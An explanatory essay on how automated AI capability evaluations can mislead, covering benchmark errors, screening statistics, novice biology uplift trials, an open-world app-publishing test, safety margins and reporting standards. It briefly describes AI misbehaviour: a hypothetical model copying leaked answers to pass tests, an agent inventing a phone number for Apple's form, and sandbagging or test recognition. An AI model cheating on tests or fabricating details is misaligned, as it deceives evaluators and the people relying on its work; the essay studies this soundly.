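### When errors cancel out

τ-bench Airline also shows how one benchmark can be wrong in both directions. An agent that does nothing can score up to 38% on it, as Zhu and colleagues found, while Kirgis and colleagues found tasks that marked agents down for following the airline's rules. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents passed only 1.6% of the faulty tasks every time.

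Kirgis and colleagues looked first at tasks that almost every agent failed, so the rise doesn't mean that every error made the original score too low.

Suppose two models can each solve 60 of 100 tasks, but faulty tests reject eight correct solutions from each. Model A copies leaked answers to eight tasks it can't solve, while Model B doesn't cheat. Model A scores 60%, which happens to be correct, and Model B scores 52%, so Model B appears worse even though the two are equally capable.

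Fixing only one of the faults makes Model A's score less accurate. The score drops to 52% if the evaluator closes the leak but leaves the faulty tests, and rises to 68% if she repairs the tests but leaves the leak. She therefore needs to count false passes and false failures separately for each subject. If all the leaked answers were in cryptography and all the faulty tests were in web security, Model A's overall score of 60% would be right, but its cryptography score would be too high and its web-security score too low.

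## Deciding whether a fast test is enough

An evaluator who has counted both kinds of error still has to decide whether to act on the score or run a slower test, such as expert red-teaming or a study of people using the model. She can use the automated test as a screen to decide whether slower work is needed, much as doctors use a routine blood test to decide which patients need a biopsy.

### What a negative result leaves open

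Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Her automated test raises an alarm for 70% of models that have the ability and for 10% of models that don't. For 100 such models, the average results would be:

| | Has the ability | Lacks the ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| No alarm | 6 | 72 | 78 |

Six of the 78 models without an alarm have the ability, so a model that tests negative still has a 7.7% chance of having it. After an alarm the chance is 64%, which is a good reason to start slower evaluation work but doesn't prove that the model has the ability.

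If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 95%, only one of the 73 models without an alarm would be dangerous, or 1.4%. Some elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, may also teach a model something new and cause more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate doubled to 20%, the chance that a model with a negative result is dangerous would be only 1.5%, but 35 of the 100 models would need slower tests instead of 27.

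A second fast test helps if its errors have different causes from the first test's. With two independent tests like the original one, two negative results leave a 2.7% chance that the model has the capability. But if the model refuses the same kind of question in both tests, the second adds almost no information.

Whether 7.7% is low enough depends on how much harm a missed ability could cause. Suppose a slower test costs $2 million and would catch 90% of the dangerous models that the fast test missed. At 7.7%, the slower test is worth the money if catching the ability would prevent at least $29 million of harm. At 1.4%, the figure is about $160 million. The starting estimate also matters, since an evaluator who began at 50% would still be at 25% after a negative result from the original test.

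### Why detection rates are rarely known

To measure a fast test's detection rate, an evaluator needs models known to have the ability, and slower tests have confirmed the ability in very few models. If the fast test detected it in seven of ten such models, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from 40% to 89%. The chance that a model has the ability despite a negative result could then be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

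Testers also tend to run slower tests only after a fast test raises an alarm, as in the UK institute's three tiers, so they learn how many alarms were false but not how many dangerous models the fast test missed. An evaluator can correct this by occasionally running the slower test on a randomly chosen model that the fast test cleared. Password-locked models are a substitute that requires fewer resources but is less realistic.

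### Novices at a screen and in the laboratory

Some of the best evidence on whether fast tests predict the results of slower ones comes from biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Two studies measured how much models of that generation helped novices.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The automated scores therefore correctly suggested that the models would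 be useful, but overstated how well these novices would do with them.

The laboratory trial gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models for eight weeks. Both groups had internet access, and the models ran without their safety filters. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

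The models may still have helped. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). This interval lies just below the one from the computer-based study, but the two studies measured different things.

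Like a fast test, this slow trial could also easily miss a moderate effect, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Its chance of detecting a tripling was 73%. Suppose an evaluator had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely. If the trial had a 5% false-alarm rate, its negative result should have lowered her probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%.

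### Why the trial and the benchmarks disagreed

Hong and colleagues suggest two main explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. The participants also may not have used the models well, since 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

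The models' mistakes were another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right DNA pieces. Only 12 of them completed the assembly task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate among those who could have succeeded from 21% to as much as 41%.

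Choosing the pieces is a computer task that a program could score, so a benchmark made of such steps might have predicted the trial's result better than general questions about virology did. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help novices.

The trial still corrected expert opinion. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would finish. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. They estimated that if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice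 as high.

High benchmark scores prompted these studies, so all of this evidence is about models that scored high enough to raise concern. It doesn't show how often a model with a low score could help someone in a laboratory.

### Fitting slow tests around releases

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost, because developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. They released four new leading models while the trial was running.

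METR's post therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a model is fairly cheap. The plan works only if a developer can respond to worrying results after release. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

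There seems to be much less evidence on how well automated scores predict what expert red-teamers find. In one example, a June 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But METR also saw it misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and, on an open-ended research problem, make poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. A pass rate on well-defined tasks would have missed the second weakness, because such tasks specify what counts as success.

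### Publishing an app

Open-world evaluations test this kind of judgment directly. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for evaluations that use long, messy tasks in real settings. Evaluators run only a few tasks, help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and study the run record closely instead of relying on a score.

They argue that benchmarks can miss what an agent can do at its best. If a CAPTCHA stops the agent, the benchmark counts the run as a failure, because nobody can step in across hundreds of tasks. Large tasks are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. For example, Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have a team of agents write a compiler.

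For their own experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple iPhone app in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to see whether the agent could deal with certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's reviewers. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app and the rest to checking whether Apple had finished its review.

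The researchers had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The only avoidable intervention came when the agent couldn't find login details it had already received.

The run record also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the store has formatting errors. A test that checked only whether the app was published would have missed these faults, because Apple accepted it.

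One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability. The true success rate could still be as low as 5%, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound after a failure. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Human help also makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved. For example, Kapoor and colleagues counted the software crash as an equipment fault, but acknowledge that this was a judgment call. Repeating the test a year later would make it a different test, because the agent could find more help online.

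The researchers told the agent it was being evaluated. This doesn't weaken the result, because the published app proves that the agent could do the job regardless of what it knew. The researchers would have learned much less if the agent had failed.

Kapoor and colleagues say they aim to find the upper bound of what agents can do, but a success gives only a lower bound on a model's best performance. These tests are therefore much better at revealing an ability that a benchmark missed than at ruling one out. A test like this one costs $1,000 and takes about eight hours to prepare, so it is practical to run on some of the models that a fast test has cleared.

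### Warning levels and safety margins

A developer can set its warning level below the score it considers dangerous instead of running more tests. Suppose 80% on a test would be dangerous. The developer might allow 5 points for chance, 10 for ability that better elicitation could bring out, and 5 for new tools that users may build before the next test. It would then begin slower tests at 60%. The allowance for elicitation is the hardest to justify, because the only way to measure how much ability better elicitation would bring out is to do that elicitation.

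A lower warning level also causes more false alarms. If it raised detection from 70% to 90% and false alarms from 10% to 30%, the chance that a model with a negative result is dangerous would fall from 7.7% to 3.4%, but 42 of 100 models would need slower tests instead of 22. Better elicitation can therefore reduce misses while sending fewer models to slower tests than a lower warning level would.

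Refusals can easily account for the whole margin between a model's score and the warning level. For example, GPT-6 Astra might have scored above the warning level on OpenAI's biology test without its refusals.

Safeguards also take months to build, so METR advises developers to start before a trial shows they need them. This is another reason for an early warning level, because a developer that waits until a model reaches the dangerous score will have no safeguards ready.

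When tests can't settle whether a model has an ability, developers often act as if it does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5, with expanded biological safeguards.

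Precautions can vary by user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Only Fable is available for general use, and it has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Both forms have the same underlying ability, but what users can elicit from them differs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that such a decision can differ between two thresholds. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. For cyber misuse, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) while it works to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. This margin applies to the safeguards, not the test score.

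Anthropic has also put less weight on fixed thresholds. Its February 2026 policy shifted the emphasis from ruling abilities in or out to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. This lets a developer use evidence that no single score captures, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they can't say in advance which result would have changed the decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the thresholds for automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. It lists as one limitation that models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

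### When a benchmark can no longer rule anything out

A rule-out claim based on a benchmark assumes that any model that can do the dangerous job can also answer the questions, so a model that can't answer them can't do the job. This argument stops working at saturation, when models answer nearly all the questions. The laboratory trial suggests that a high score doesn't prove a model can do the job either, so a saturated benchmark doesn't support a conclusion either way.

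In the screening example, saturation is like raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 95%. Even if the test detected every dangerous model, an alarm would then raise the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 21%. METR notes that developers could once help rule out biological risks by showing that models did worse than experts on benchmarks, but that models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks.

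Very hard tasks can have the same problem. METR chose its 38 software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, but the tasks were too few or too easy to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. That judgment may be right, but the test alone doesn't establish it.

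The next review relied even more on other evidence. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher at Anthropic, and the model's strong result on one task about training a small language model quickly. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

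Developers can also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 in this way. Their biology test results differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Such comparisons save time, but small differences can add up. If a developer treats any gain under 3 points as modest, five successive models could gain nearly 15 points in total without prompting a new assessment. The developer should compare each model with the last one that had a full assessment, and run a new full assessment from time to time.

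The comparison also depends on how good the original tests were. In an outside review of Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that the newest automated test for the higher biological threshold dated from May 2026, three months before the model's release. An old test can still be good, but each new model is more likely to saturate it.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns some of this advice into commitments. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

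The code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is right for the conditions tested, and external validity means it is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. A test with a perfect answer key can still lack external validity if it doesn't resemble anything users do.

Signatories to the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, for instance through sandbagging. Their elicitation effort must match what realistic attackers could manage and how people are likely to use the model, including the tools they would have. Signatories should also include a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

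The code doesn't set a minimum detection rate or say how large the margin should be. "State of the art" also changes as methods improve, so a procedure that was good enough last year may fall short today. But a developer that tested a model with one plain prompt and a small token budget would have trouble meeting the standard.

### What a report has to contain

A reader can judge a score only if the report describes the conditions behind it. Kapoor and colleagues ask for a clear statement of the ability being measured, a record of all human help, the cost, and public run records that others can check. They wrote this advice for open-world tests, but most of it suits automated ones too. Under the EU code, developers should tell regulators how they tested, scored and elicited the model, and include random samples of its inputs and outputs.

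The report should also describe the evaluators' access and independence. METR discloses that it reviewed Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and formed its views by September 23, using the model and some information from Anthropic. It also discloses that it let Anthropic review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Readers can then see that the November summary reflects what METR knew in September and that Anthropic could influence the wording.

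The table applies these requirements to the part of the study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI models answered the biology questions alone.

| What a reader needs | What the study reports | What it means for the score |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | How models alone compare with novices who use them | Ordinary performance is enough; no upper bound is needed. |
| Items | Eight benchmarks, two of them with questions available online | Models may have seen some questions in training. |
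| Prompts | Question sets without solved examples | Better prompts might raise the score. |
| Refusals | Scored as zero on the long virology task | The score may be too low. |
| Number of runs | Ten for each of four models on the virology task | Readers can tell a steady result from a lucky one. |
| Scoring | Models had to pick out every correct statement among 4 to 10 | Random guessing would succeed at most about 6% of the time. |
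| Human comparison | Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI | More time might have raised the experts' scores. |

The section on the model runs gives no token budget and mentions no attempt to improve the prompts. One of the eight benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, has many disputed answer keys in biology. Wrong keys affect the scores of both novices and models, so they matter less when comparing the two than when interpreting either score alone.

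Most of these gaps would make the models look weaker than they are, so the finding that models often beat the novices who used them is fairly safe, except perhaps on the two benchmarks with public questions. But a low score from this setup would be poor evidence that a model lacked the ability. To make that claim, a developer would need to tune the prompts, test larger token budgets and repeat the runs with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.
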